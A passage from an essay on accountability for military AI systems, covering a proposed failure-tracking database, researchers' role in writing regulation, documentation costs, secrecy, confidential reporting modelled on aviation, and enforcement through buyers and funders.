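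The research field is valuable because it includes the question of whether anyone should build the system, which groups that promise trustworthy military software often leave to others. The database could also have helped the farmer. An entry for the mapping algorithm would list drift over open fields, an entry for the recognition program would list tractors, and the developers would have to consider how the two capabilities interact.

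Conn and colleagues want the database to set out who is responsible at each stage, but none of its 11 fields is for a person's name. The facial-recognition example contains many questions and no test results. For each stage, the database should record the name of whoever made the decision, the date and the evidence they used. The developers of Athena AI, the Australian system for recognising protected people and objects, already list a responsible person for each remaining ethical risk.

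### Researchers as authors of the rules

Researchers who cannot track every copy of an algorithm might still help write the rules for its military use. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI researchers should take part in every stage of regulation. According to the paper, researchers often do not know that armed forces use their work, while armed forces complain that they lack AI expertise.

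They would apply stricter oversight to systems that meet two criteria. First, the system must need machine learning to function, and the machine learning must bring risks such as misidentification or poor performance in unfamiliar places. Second, the system must contribute to targeting or to decisions about lethal force, with or without human oversight. The second criterion covers software that advises a commander, and their examples include Project Maven and Lavender. It would not cover a driverless supply truck or a triage program, although both can contribute to deaths.

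Simmons-Edler and colleagues make five recommendations:

- ban AI from making nuclear launch decisions, even under human oversight
- develop international standards for testing AI weapons
- ban AI systems that give battlefield orders to human soldiers
- clarify when civilian AI models, data and computers become lawful military targets
- have universities and companies declare how they will keep civilian research separate from military work, disclose military funding and let people choose whether to take part

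Researchers could help most with the testing standards. A vehicle-recognition researcher knows that a program trained in forests may fail in a desert, and can write a test for it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would prioritize performance in realistic conditions over interpretability, which suits a drone operator who mainly needs to know when the software fails.

The worry that even individual researchers could become lawful targets if someone reuses their work in a weapon is probably overstated. The laws of war treat people and objects differently, and civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, designing weapons does not normally count as direct participation. A data centre that runs a targeting program is much more likely to be a lawful target than the person who wrote an early version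 of the program.

Someone who agrees with Forge could also object that better tests make better weapons, so helping to write them is weapons research. This objection is partly right, because an army will use a reliable recognition program more often. Still, if the army will deploy the program anyway, a test that finds the tractor error protects the farmer. A researcher can also help write a ban on a particular use without improving any weapon.

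### Cost, secrecy and enforcement

A weapons company could afford to complete the databases. For a drone with 20 autonomous capabilities, filling in 11 fields for each makes 220 entries, and there are 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 pairs of capabilities that might interact. At two hours for each entry and each pair, the work would take 820 hours, or about five months for one person. The developers could not repeat all of it after every weekly update, so they would need a rule for deciding which changes matter. The volunteers who maintain an open-source mapping package could reasonably be expected to complete only the four fields of the public entry.

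Secrecy is a bigger problem than cost. The developers' own database would contain the most useful information about failures, but Conn and colleagues only encourage developers to share new uses and risks with the public database, so whoever wrote the mapping algorithm might never hear about the farm. Armed forces also have a legitimate reason to keep such records secret, because a list of a drone's weaknesses would help an enemy defeat it.

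Aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of safety problems from pilots and others, removed the names and published the lessons. The US aviation regulator generally does not penalise people who promptly report their own unintentional violations. A body with security clearance could similarly tell a researcher that an algorithm drifts over open fields without revealing which drone or war was involved.

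Harsh punishment could undermine such a system. Miller suggests that criminal liability might extend to members of an institution who failed to prevent or report what others did. That would give people a reason to report colleagues, but also to hide any sign that they themselves had noticed a problem.

The proposals include few means of enforcement. Aviation authorities can ground an aircraft, and independent investigators can examine its records, but armed forces mostly investigate themselves. Conn and colleagues propose no penalty for leaving a field blank. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want a voluntary international consortium to set the testing standards, but each government would still test its own systems. Existing international declarations have the same weakness. According to Liivoja, about 60 states have endorsed the US-sponsored declaration on military AI, but it is not binding.

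Buyers and funders are better placed to enforce these duties. A defence agency could withhold the recognition researcher's final payment until it receives error rates for civilian vehicles, and could refuse to accept the engineer's drone until someone has tested the components together. The mapping author has no such contract. A journal could require a list of known failures before publishing the algorithm, but couldn't make a drone company read it.
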